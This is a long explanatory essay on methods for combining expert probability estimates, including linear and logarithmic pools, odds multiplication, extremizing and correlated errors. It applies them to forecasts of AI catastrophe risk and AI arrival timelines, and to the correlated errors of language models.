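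The order can matter even more for AI risk. The researcher's 20% came from a 50% chance of AI that outperforms people at every task and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and her colleague's 0.1% came from 5% and 2%. Suppose such AI arrives. If they learn this and then average their estimates of catastrophe, they get 21%. If they average beforehand, they start with a 27.5% chance that the AI arrives and a 10.05% chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe. When it arrives, they divide the second number by the first and get about 37%.

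The gap arises because she had thought such AI ten times as likely as he had, so updating the average in effect gives her ten elevenths of the weight. A defender of the linear pool could say that she deserves the extra weight because she was right about timelines, and that the mistake is to go back to equal weights. But being right about timelines is little evidence about whether people could control such AI. With the logarithmic pool, each keeps half the weight, and the answer is about 10% whether they update or pool first.

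The logarithmic pool also has a flaw: the probability it gives an event can depend on how the experts divide the remaining probability among other outcomes. Only linear pools avoid this. Suppose the possible outcomes are a catastrophe, a stall in AI progress, and a safe transformation of the economy. One expert gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. Their geometric averages are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.28, which sum to about 0.67. Dividing by this total gives catastrophe a probability of 15%, although both experts said 10%. If they had been asked only whether there would be a catastrophe, the same formula would have given 10%. The effect grows as the experts disagree more about the other outcomes. If one had given 89.9% to a stall and 0.1% to a safe transformation, and the other had done the reverse, the pool would have given catastrophe about 63%.

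Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which this behaviour looks sensible. One expert nearly rules out the first of three outcomes and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. The other expert does the same with the second outcome. The logarithmic pool then gives the third outcome about 95%, which is reasonable if each expert has found strong evidence against a different outcome. Similarly, one of the AI experts might have evidence against a safe transformation and the other might have evidence against a stall, which would make catastrophe more likely than either thought. But if they have read the same papers and simply disagree about where AI is heading, they have no such evidence to combine, and the extra 5 percentage points come from the formula.

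The linear pool can be the right way to use a group's evidence, although Dietrich and List conclude that it can be defended as a fair procedure for representing the group but not for this purpose. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a case in which it gives exactly the right answer. Suppose that one of two theories of advanced AI is correct, that nobody knows which, and that two experts each report the probability of catastrophe under a different theory. The overall probability is then the average of the two reports, weighted by the probability of each theory.

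### Other people's estimates as evidence

On a yes-or-no question, both pools always give an answer between the lowest estimate and the highest. That can be badly wrong when people have different evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a disease that affects 0.1% of people, and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease to about 1%. Suppose the patient tests positive on two such tests, and two doctors each see a different one of the results. Both doctors say 1%, so both pools give 1%. But if the tests err independently, the two results together raise the probability to about 9%.

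Unanimity therefore isn't as safe a requirement as it seems. If several people have each found separate evidence that moved their probabilities in the same direction, the group has more evidence than any one of them, so its probability should usually move further than theirs did.

A more general method treats each person's estimate as an observation. Easwaran and colleagues trace it to work by Winkler in 1968 and by Morris in the 1970s. The researcher asks how likely her colleague was to say 0.1% if the world is headed for catastrophe, and how likely he was to say it if the world is not. If she thinks he was five times as likely to say it in a safe world, she divides her odds by five and goes from 20% to about 5%. If he would have said 0.1% about any new technology, whatever the facts, his estimate is no evidence and she stays at 20%. The method can also account for a pundit who is usually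 wrong, by treating his confidence in a claim as a reason to doubt it.

In principle, this method takes into account everything the researcher might know about her colleague, including his biases and how far his evidence overlaps with hers. But she may barely know him, and she would need to have considered in advance every combination of things that people might say. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that with just two claims, and two peers who give their probabilities in tenths, she would have to consider more than 300,000 possibilities.

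There is a much simpler formula for people who started from the same prior and then found independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of that person's evidence. To combine two people's evidence, you multiply the prior odds by both strengths. If you multiply the two people's odds instead, you count the prior twice, so you have to divide by it once:

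combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) ÷ prior odds

Two people's evidence is independent here if, once you know whether the catastrophe will happen, learning one person's evidence wouldn't help you predict the other's. With more than two people, you multiply all their odds and divide by the prior odds once for each person after the first. The order of the people doesn't affect the answer, as it would if you averaged with each person in turn.

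Suppose two experts both say 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they started from 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, each found evidence that catastrophe is less likely than they had thought, and the combined odds are 1 to 81, or about 1%. If they started from 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, each found evidence that it is more likely, and the combined odds are 99 to 81, or 55%. If they started from 10%, neither found evidence in either direction, and the combined probability stays at 10%.

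Giving people equal weight therefore does not always mean splitting the difference between them. Easwaran and colleagues take equal weight to mean only that the answer should depend on the figures and not on who gave which. Both pools meet this condition when the weights are equal, and so does multiplying the odds. The formula also fits Elga's version of the equal weight view. If you had known beforehand that independent evidence would move two people from 1% to 10% each, you would have put the probability at 55%.

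Christensen gives an example of a doctor who is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging the two probabilities would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although she has just learned that someone else reached her answer. Multiplying the odds would raise it to 99.9%, even from a prior of 50%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and object that linear averaging can never produce it.

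The choice of formula matters more when the risks are small. For estimates of 30% and 80%, the linear pool gives 55%, the logarithmic pool gives 57%, and multiplying the odds from a 50% prior gives 63%. For the researcher's 20% and her colleague's 0.1%, the same three methods give 10%, 1.6% and 0.025%. Multiplying from a 1% prior gives 2.4%. If one person's estimate equals the prior, that person has learned nothing and multiplying gives the other's estimate, which is her 20% if the prior was 0.1% and his 0.1% if it was 20%.

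But the researcher and her colleague have read the same papers and gone through each other's arguments, so multiplying their odds would count most of their evidence twice. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. They recommend multiplication for people who share a common background but otherwise have separate information. Most groups of experts fall between these two cases, and experts who learned from one another may also make the same mistakes.

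It can be hard to tell whether two people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex but, according to philosophical lore, can't say how they do it. Two of them may look at the same chick and respond to different features. Similarly, two AI researchers may read the same paper and notice different things in it.

Multiplication can also go wrong when the evidence is independent. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and others land heads two times in three. Each has separate evidence about which kind they drew, and each gives a 60% chance of heads. Multiplying their odds from a 50% prior gives 69%, higher than the chance for any coin in the urn. They should instead combine their opinions about which kind of coin it is and then work out the chance of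 heads, which comes to about 62%. The same could be true of AI if catastrophe depends partly on unforeseeable events, such as who is in power when a dangerous system appears. Two experts who agree that the risk is 10% may both understand the situation well without having any evidence about how those events will turn out.

### Moving the average away from a baseline

In log odds, multiplication is a stronger version of the logarithmic pool. The difference between a person's log odds and the prior log odds, L₀, measures the strength of that person's evidence. If n people have independent evidence, these differences add up, so the combined log odds are n times as far from L₀ as the average of their log odds. If they all have the same evidence, it should count only once, so the combined log odds equal the average.

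Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that averaging can understate the strength of combined evidence. Suppose two people start with the same opinions about a coin's bias. Each then watches a different 100 tosses and sees 70 heads, so together they have seen 140 heads in 200 tosses. Combining their new opinions with the logarithmic pool gives the same result as if they had seen only 70 heads in 100, which is the same proportion of heads but half the evidence. By contrast, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about chances like this one, multiplying probabilities in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

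Since real experts usually share some of their evidence but not all of it, the best answer often lies between these extremes. Extremizing means moving the average further from a baseline by some factor d:

extremized log odds = baseline log odds + d × (average log odds − baseline log odds)

In this simple picture, d is 1 if all the experts have the same evidence and n if their evidence is independent. Choosing d is hard because we don't know how much evidence they share.

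In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for a rule for that problem that does well even in the worst case. They first show that no rule can guarantee anything without some assumption about the experts' evidence. Suppose two people each see one toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the two tosses differ. Both say 50%, and no formula can improve on that, although anyone who saw both tosses would know the answer.

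They therefore assume that information has diminishing returns, so learning what another expert knows helps less when you already know what many others know. Their precise condition, projective substitutes, is that if two groups of experts both learn what some further expert knows, it must not become harder for one group to predict the other's estimate.

They score a rule by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees at least 20%. Averaging their estimates guarantees about 34%, and averaging and then extremizing by the right factor guarantees about 41%. The factor depends on the number of experts and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as that number grows. The factor is a compromise because whoever combines the estimates can't tell whether the experts all know the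 same thing, which would call for no extremizing, or all know different things, which would call for a lot.

The theorem also requires a known prior as the baseline, and it concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, with accuracy measured by squared error. Applied directly to probabilities, the rule can give impossible results. If a large group averages 10% and the baseline is 50%, moving the average 1.73 times as far from the baseline gives −19%.

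Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, avoids impossible answers by applying the factor to log odds. He describes this as his own extension of the theorem and reports Neyman's doubts about it. Neyman thought the baseline's meaning was unclear in this setting, and that forecasters should ultimately choose the factor by testing it on data. One of the theorem's authors also suggested that groups whose estimates are close together should extremize less, because their members probably share more information.

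People often extremize away from 50%, but using that baseline for AI catastrophe would be a large assumption. If a large group's average log odds correspond to 10%, extremizing by a factor of 1.73 gives about 2% with a baseline of 50% and about 39% with a baseline of 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on a baseline that no one in the group gave.

For questions with a relevant track record, Sevilla considers using as a baseline the share of earlier forecasting questions whose answer turned out to be yes. There are no earlier AI catastrophes or near-identical questions from which to calculate that share. A reader of his post suggested asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and using their answers as the baseline for the experts. But people who have never studied AI may have picked up opinions about it from the news. The two sides in the 2023 project on AI risk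 would probably also choose different baselines, because they started from different assumptions, so the choice would bring their original disagreement back into the formula.

### Three cards

An example by the philosopher Toby Ord shows that no formula can work from the numbers alone. Sevilla cites it as a case that breaks the assumption of diminishing returns. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to Ann, Ben and Carl. The highest card wins. Ann and Ben each look at their own card and privately tell you the probability that Carl will win. Both say 50%. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so Carl must have it and is certain to win.

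If Ann had the king, she would have said 0%, so she doesn't have it. Neither does Ben, for the same reason. Carl must have it, and the probability that he will win is 100%.

Now suppose Ann and Ben are waiting for someone to toss a fair coin, and both give heads a 50% chance. They are right, so the combined answer should be 50%. Their two numbers are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those numbers must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Changing the weights doesn't help, because every weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

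Knowing the prior isn't enough either. Before anyone looked at a card, Carl had a one-in-three chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying Ann's odds by Ben's and dividing by the prior odds gives 2 to 1, or 67%. This is closer to the right answer but still too low, because their evidence isn't independent. If Carl doesn't have the king, either Ann or Ben must have it, so they can't both say 50%. To get to 100%, you have to know the rules of the game and work out what each of them must have seen.

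## Which average suits AI risk estimates and timelines?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 10%, and averaging their log odds gives about 1.7%. A researcher who gives both groups equal weight can therefore get a sixfold difference in risk from the formula alone. The gap grows as the lower estimate falls:

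| Sceptics' estimate (the other group stays at 20%) | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.54% |
| 0.0012% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |

Each tenfold drop in the sceptics' estimate divides the log-odds average by about three but leaves the average of the probabilities almost unchanged. Extreme confidence in catastrophe similarly pulls the log-odds average up. Averaging Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% with the sceptics' 0.12% gives 50% using probabilities and 78% using log odds.

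One person can also shift a larger group's average. If nine people say 20% and a tenth says one in a billion, the average probability is 18%, but averaging log odds gives 3.5%. The median stays at 20%, so it is a safer choice when some answers may be careless.

### Tests on resolved questions

In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on geopolitics. Averaging log odds beat both averaging probabilities and taking the median, and extremizing the log-odds average did better still. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) also reports that the extremized version significantly outperformed other methods in a large geopolitical contest. Sevilla cautions that Satopää's team chose the extremizing factor with hindsight. In an older experiment by Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and there was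 little difference between averaging log odds and averaging probabilities.

One analyst later compared several formulas on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. The table shows two measures of error, so lower numbers are better. The Brier score is the average squared error, and the log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

| Formula | Brier, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log loss, recent forecasts count more |
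|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Average of log odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average of log odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

Averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities on both measures. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, averaging log odds gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 69%, compared with 68% for averaging probabilities. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped more than changing the formula did.

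Even this small advantage might have come from the forecasters' caution. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, so it does better when forecasters are underconfident, as Metaculus users were before 2020. Sevilla checked this by extremizing both averages, each by the factor that best fit the data. The two averages then had identical Brier scores, but the log-odds average still had a slightly lower log loss. So it seems to have some advantage of its own when forecasts are extreme, although factors chosen in hindsight may not work on new questions.

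A newer test gives a less clear result. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set aside the best AI model in each group, pooled forecasts from pairs of the other models, and compared each pair with the best model. With equal weights, averaging probabilities matched or beat the best model for 70 of the 1,121 pairs, and averaging log odds did so for 52. But averaging log odds came within 5% of the best model's Brier score slightly more often, for 375 pairs compared with 345.

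When Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the linear formula succeeded for 315 pairs and the log-odds formula for 84. Those weights did not have to sum to 1, so the linear formula could also correct models whose probabilities were generally too high. Nobody can fit such weights for AI catastrophe, because there are no earlier catastrophes to fit them to.

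Other developers still prefer log odds. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that forecasts each question five times and averages the log odds. The paper calls this preference "empirical, not formal", since a simple proof supports averaging probabilities.

### Why the tests say little about extinction

On most resolved questions, the two averages are too close for the choice to matter. In Sevilla's simulations with ten forecasters, the averages usually differed by at most three percentage points when the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. The Metaculus comparison covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it included none as low as the sceptics' 0.12%.

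Tammet and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong formula in simulations where they knew the right one. With two rival theories, where averaging probabilities is exactly right, averaging log odds lost only 0.002 bits per question, meaning it gave the actual outcome about 0.1% less probability, in relative terms, than the right formula did. But few of the simulated forecasts were as far apart as 20% and 0.12%. If one of those two estimates is right, and each is equally likely to be, averaging their log odds loses about 0.14 bits, or 70 times as much.

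Testing the formulas on disagreements this large would require many questions on which similar groups had given similar answers. If 1.7% of the events happened, it would take about 50 independent questions to favour the log-odds average over the other average by a factor of 20. AI catastrophe by 2100 is only one question, and if none occurred, that would favour the log-odds average by a factor of just 1.09.

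### Sevilla and Ord

With so little evidence from tests, the choice depends mostly on what the estimates mean. Sevilla recommends averaging log odds by default, partly because it is externally Bayesian and averaging probabilities discards information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider said 1 in 10,000 instead, the average probability would stay at about 5%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%.

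Toby Ord replied with an example in which one option is certain to be worth 10, and the other is worth 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble's expected value is about 25 if you average their probabilities, so you should take it, but about 5 if you average their log odds, so you should refuse.

Ord then supposed that the more doubtful expert had said one in a billion. If you averaged log odds, you would now refuse the gamble even if the prize were 500,000, because you would value the gamble at only about 5. Ord thinks this is clearly wrong, because the gamble is worth thousands if there is a reasonable chance that the expert who said 10% is right.

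Averaging probabilities can also go wrong. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%. These figures imply expected lives of 10 and 1,000 years, so if each expert is equally likely to be right, the institution's expected life is 505 years. Averaging the two probabilities gives an annual risk of 5.05%, which implies an expected life of only about 20 years. Averaging the log odds implies nearly 100 years.

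The mistake was to assume that the annual risk stays at 5.05%, and correcting it doesn't require a different kind of average. That figure is correct for the first year, but every year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. The probability of failure in the next year therefore falls to about 2.7% after ten years and 0.15% after 50. Researchers who think that one of several experts is right should calculate the quantity they want under each expert's view and then average the results.

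Sevilla objected that the best way to combine estimates can't depend on how someone plans to use the answer. If the experts' statements justify a 1% probability, you should use 1% both when forecasting and when betting. This seems right, and Ord's examples don't really contradict it. They favour averaging probabilities because Ord assumes that one of the experts is right and you don't know which. If both experts had already taken each other's reasoning into account, an estimate of 0.1% would mean something different.

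Sevilla accepted that averaging probabilities is right when experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions. He still preferred averaging log odds when each expert has weighed all the arguments and reports an overall view. Ord agreed that different assumptions call for different formulas, but doubted that experts' very low probabilities usually reflect such weighing. Scientists often build a model, calculate a chance of one in a trillion, and report that number without allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong.

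### Which case fits AI risk?

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 project suggests that they were not giving their overall views, even though participants had spent eight weeks hearing the other side. If a sceptic thought there was a 5% chance that the concerned group was right to say 20%, that alone would add one percentage point to her estimate. An estimate of 0.12% allows at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group was right. Either the sceptics were more than 99% sure that the other group was wrong, or they were mainly reporting what followed from their own picture of the world.

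The second explanation fits the groups' different starting assumptions. It is harder to tell how much the concerned participants had already lowered their estimates in deference to the sceptics. Someone whose own reasoning led to 40% could have reached 20% by giving the sceptics an even chance of being right. Averaging 20% with 0.12% would then count the sceptics' view twice.

If the estimates come from rival worldviews, averaging probabilities is the better method, but the weights still need to be justified. Using equal weights means treating each group as equally likely to be right. Averaging log odds gives 1.7%, the same result as a weighted average of the probabilities that gives the concerned group's 20% an 8% chance of being right and the sceptics' 0.12% a 92% chance. A researcher who prefers 1.7% should therefore ask whether she is 92% confident that the sceptics are right.

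The case for averaging log odds is that the person with the more extreme estimate may know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who followed the same developing story but stopped at different times. Those who had followed it longest tended to have the most extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds did better because it gave those forecasts more influence.

But extreme estimates don't always reflect more knowledge. The same essay describes two experts predicting the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's estimate is less extreme, but only that expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin.

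Similarly, someone who starts from how rarely species die out would think an estimate of 20% needs remarkable evidence, while someone who starts from 50% would think that of 0.12%. Averaging log odds gives the sceptics more influence because 0.12% is further from 50% than 20% is, but few people on either side start at 50%.

### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

One well-known low estimate depends heavily on the same choice of average. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The essay was a 2022 entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone built advanced AI.

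Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps on the way to a catastrophe. The questions included how hard alignment would be and whether AI systems that sought power could go on to disempower humanity. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler had used the same method to show that uncertainty about each step in the origin of intelligent life can explain why we see no aliens.

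About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The results lean low because each is a product of probabilities, which one low answer can reduce greatly but one high answer can raise only a little. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the result to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. Bates summarised the 5,000 results by averaging their log odds, which gave 1.6%. Averaging their probabilities gives 9.65%.

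Critics of the essay replied that if these are possible worlds and we live in one of them, the overall risk is the ordinary average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you will have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a game. Before the toss, your chance of winning is 25%, so you should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Averaging the log odds would put your chance at 9% and lead you to refuse. The simulation also gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. That alone implies an overall risk of at least 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%.

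Bates answered that the simulated results may be more like forecasts than outcomes, in which case averaging log odds could be appropriate. But no one made those 5,000 forecasts, since each combined answers from different people. Mixing answers in this way can itself lower the average. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their own overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the simulation also combines one person's first answer with the other's second, the average drops to 25%.

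Another objection is that the result depends on how the steps are framed. Bates took the list from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen. If humanity instead had to get six things right to survive, with a 60% chance of each, its chance of survival would be 4.7%, and the same kind of survey would make catastrophe look very likely. Respondents may also give middling answers to unfamiliar questions, which lowers the estimated risk when catastrophe requires every step and raises it when survival does.

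Bates cares more about the spread of results than about the 1.6%, and compares AI risk to buying a house with a 10% annual chance of fire. If the buyer learns that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance, the buyer should find out who wired the house before deciding whether to rewire it. That is good advice if the spread reflects something people can discover, but Bates's spread comes from disagreement among survey respondents and may not correspond to any discoverable fact.

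### Pooling dates

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive raise a more complicated version of the same problem, because each person has a whole distribution over dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026, one forecaster's median is the end of 2029, three years away, and another's is the end of 2045, 19 years away. Suppose also that each puts an 80% chance on the wait being between a third of their median wait and three times that median, and that both distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

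There are three common ways to combine two forecasts of when AI will arrive. Mixing averages the two probabilities that AI arrives by each date. Multiplying densities means taking the geometric mean of the two density curves at each date and rescaling the result. This is the logarithmic pool applied to dates. Averaging quantiles means averaging the dates by which each forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving, then averaging their median dates, and so on.

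| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance by end of 2029 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2029 | 2027–2035 | 50% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 2045 | 2033–2083 | 2% | 39% |
| Mixing | 2034 | 2028–2066 | 26% | 20% |
| Multiplying densities | 2034 | 2029–2049 | 14% | 9% |
| Averaging quantiles | 2037 | 2030–2059 | 6% | 18% |

In this example, mixing and multiplying densities give the same median but very different chances of an early or late arrival. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the linear pool, which mixes densities, tends to preserve disagreement, while the logarithmic pool, which multiplies them, emphasises the outcomes on which forecasters agree. Multiplying therefore favours the 2030s, which both forecasters consider possible.

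Averaging quantiles makes sense if the two forecasters largely agree on how AI will develop but disagree about how fast. It is a poor way to represent a dispute about whether present methods will soon lead to advanced AI. The first forecaster gives an even chance of arrival by 2029, but the combined forecast gives 6%. The result also depends on the scale. In this example, averaging the logarithms of the waits instead of the dates gives exactly the same result as multiplying densities.

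Mixing fits best if one of the two views is right and nobody knows which. It may spread the probability too widely if the forecasters have separate evidence that would narrow the range when combined. Peng and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that a linear pool can need recalibrating even when every forecaster in it is well calibrated. But people who forecast AI share most of their evidence, so combining their views probably can't narrow the range much.

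### Broad timelines

Ord argued in 2026 that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over dates. He says that to have a narrow one, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of the well-informed people who disagree with you sees the matter more clearly. He also points out that the experts' own distributions are broad and overlap a lot, even when their medians are far apart.

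Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading advocate of short timelines, is an example. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. For superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195. Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario, gave an 80% interval of 2028 to 2165.

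Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. He cites the AI researcher Ege Erdil for the longer end of the debate and Dario Amodei for the shorter end. Erdil gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while Amodei said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

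These people are forecasting different things, so some of the gaps between their dates aren't disagreements. AI might match top experts years before companies use it for all remote work. Ord compares three forecasts of the same event, made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil, for when AI would be able to replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were very different, but Ord thinks mixing their distributions is a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

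Ord's argument doesn't imply that everyone should move towards a middle date. If the first forecaster in the table adopts the mixture, her median becomes only about five years later, but the probability she gives to a date after 2050 rises from 1% to 20%. If the second forecaster adopts it, the probability she gives to arrival by 2029 rises from 2% to 26%. For timelines, deferring may change the extremes more than the median, and a researcher who reports only a median leaves out most of the effect.

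Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that distributions should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thinks work aimed at short timelines does more good because fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, the danger would be greater, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. He also expects most of this work to remain useful if AI takes longer. Ord agrees that people should prepare for an early arrival, but worries that those already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field.

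Greenblatt says that deferring to other experts makes his distribution over AI timelines a little wider and his median only somewhat later, and also raises his probability that AI will arrive very soon. In public he usually gives figures closer to his view before deferring, so that other people don't defer to opinions he took from someone else.

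## How much is agreement worth among experts who learned from one another?

Few people leave out what they took from others as carefully as Greenblatt does. If 50 colleagues tell the researcher that the probability of AI catastrophe is about 20%, they may have reached that figure separately, or most of them may have picked it up from the same few people. The averaging formulas give the same answer in both cases.

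### Fifty experts worth three

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the log odds of catastrophe that a perfect reader of all the evidence would give. Each estimate is the right answer plus an error. Each error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help you predict another's, while if r is 1, all the experts make the same error.

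The variance of the summed errors contains σ² once for each expert and rσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ways to pick one expert and then another. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent experts whose average would be just as accurate:

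effective number of experts = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 50 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 50 experts are worth 50/15.7, or about 3.2 independent ones. The first ten alone are worth 2.7, and adding more experts can't raise the total above 1/r, or 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) credits them with the formula. Correlation also weakens the case for extremizing, which assumes that people hold separate evidence.

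When some experts are more accurate than others, the best weight for a less accurate expert can be negative. Suppose one expert's errors are typically twice as large as another's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The weights that minimise the variance are 4/3 for the better expert and −1/3 for the worse one. If the better expert says 12% and the worse one says 27%, applying these weights to the log-odds gives a combined estimate of about 9%, which is lower than either. The worse expert mostly makes the better expert's mistakes in an exaggerated form, so a much higher answer from the worse expert suggests that both are too high.

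If the correlation were 0.3 instead, the worse expert would get a weight of about +0.1 and the combined estimate would be 13%. So the researcher would need to know the correlation fairly well just to tell which way a weak expert's estimate should move hers. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise found that the combined result is quite sensitive to the assumed dependence.

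For AI catastrophe, she has almost no way to find out what r is, because measuring it requires data on experts' errors across many similar questions with known answers. She could guess. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that people judge correlations somewhat better when they have experience with the variables, but nobody has experience of how experts' errors about AI catastrophe are correlated.

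She can't work it out from how much the experts disagree, either. The expected variance of their estimates around their own average is σ²(1 − r), and many combinations of σ² and r give the same value. Suppose 50 experts' log odds have a variance of 1 around their average. If r is 0 and σ² is 1, the average is typically off by only 0.14. But the experts would be just as divided if r were 0.9 and σ² were 10, and then the average would typically be off by about 3, enough to turn a correct answer of 20% into 1% or 83%.

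### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how correlated AI models' errors are because they can give the models thousands of questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

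In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones. But the majority vote of 100 such annotators defined the right answer, so an error made by most of them would have counted as correct.

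The newest models may be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, made ten judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

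Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three leading models alone. The formula compares a group with one of its own typical members, so a varied group of weak judges can have a high effective number and still be less accurate than a few good ones. The researcher shouldn't seek out people who know little about AI just because their errors are different.

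Forecasting is closer to her problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 resolved questions. At that correlation, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Part of the 0.77 must also come from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters each have good reason to give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points, though neither has made a mistake.

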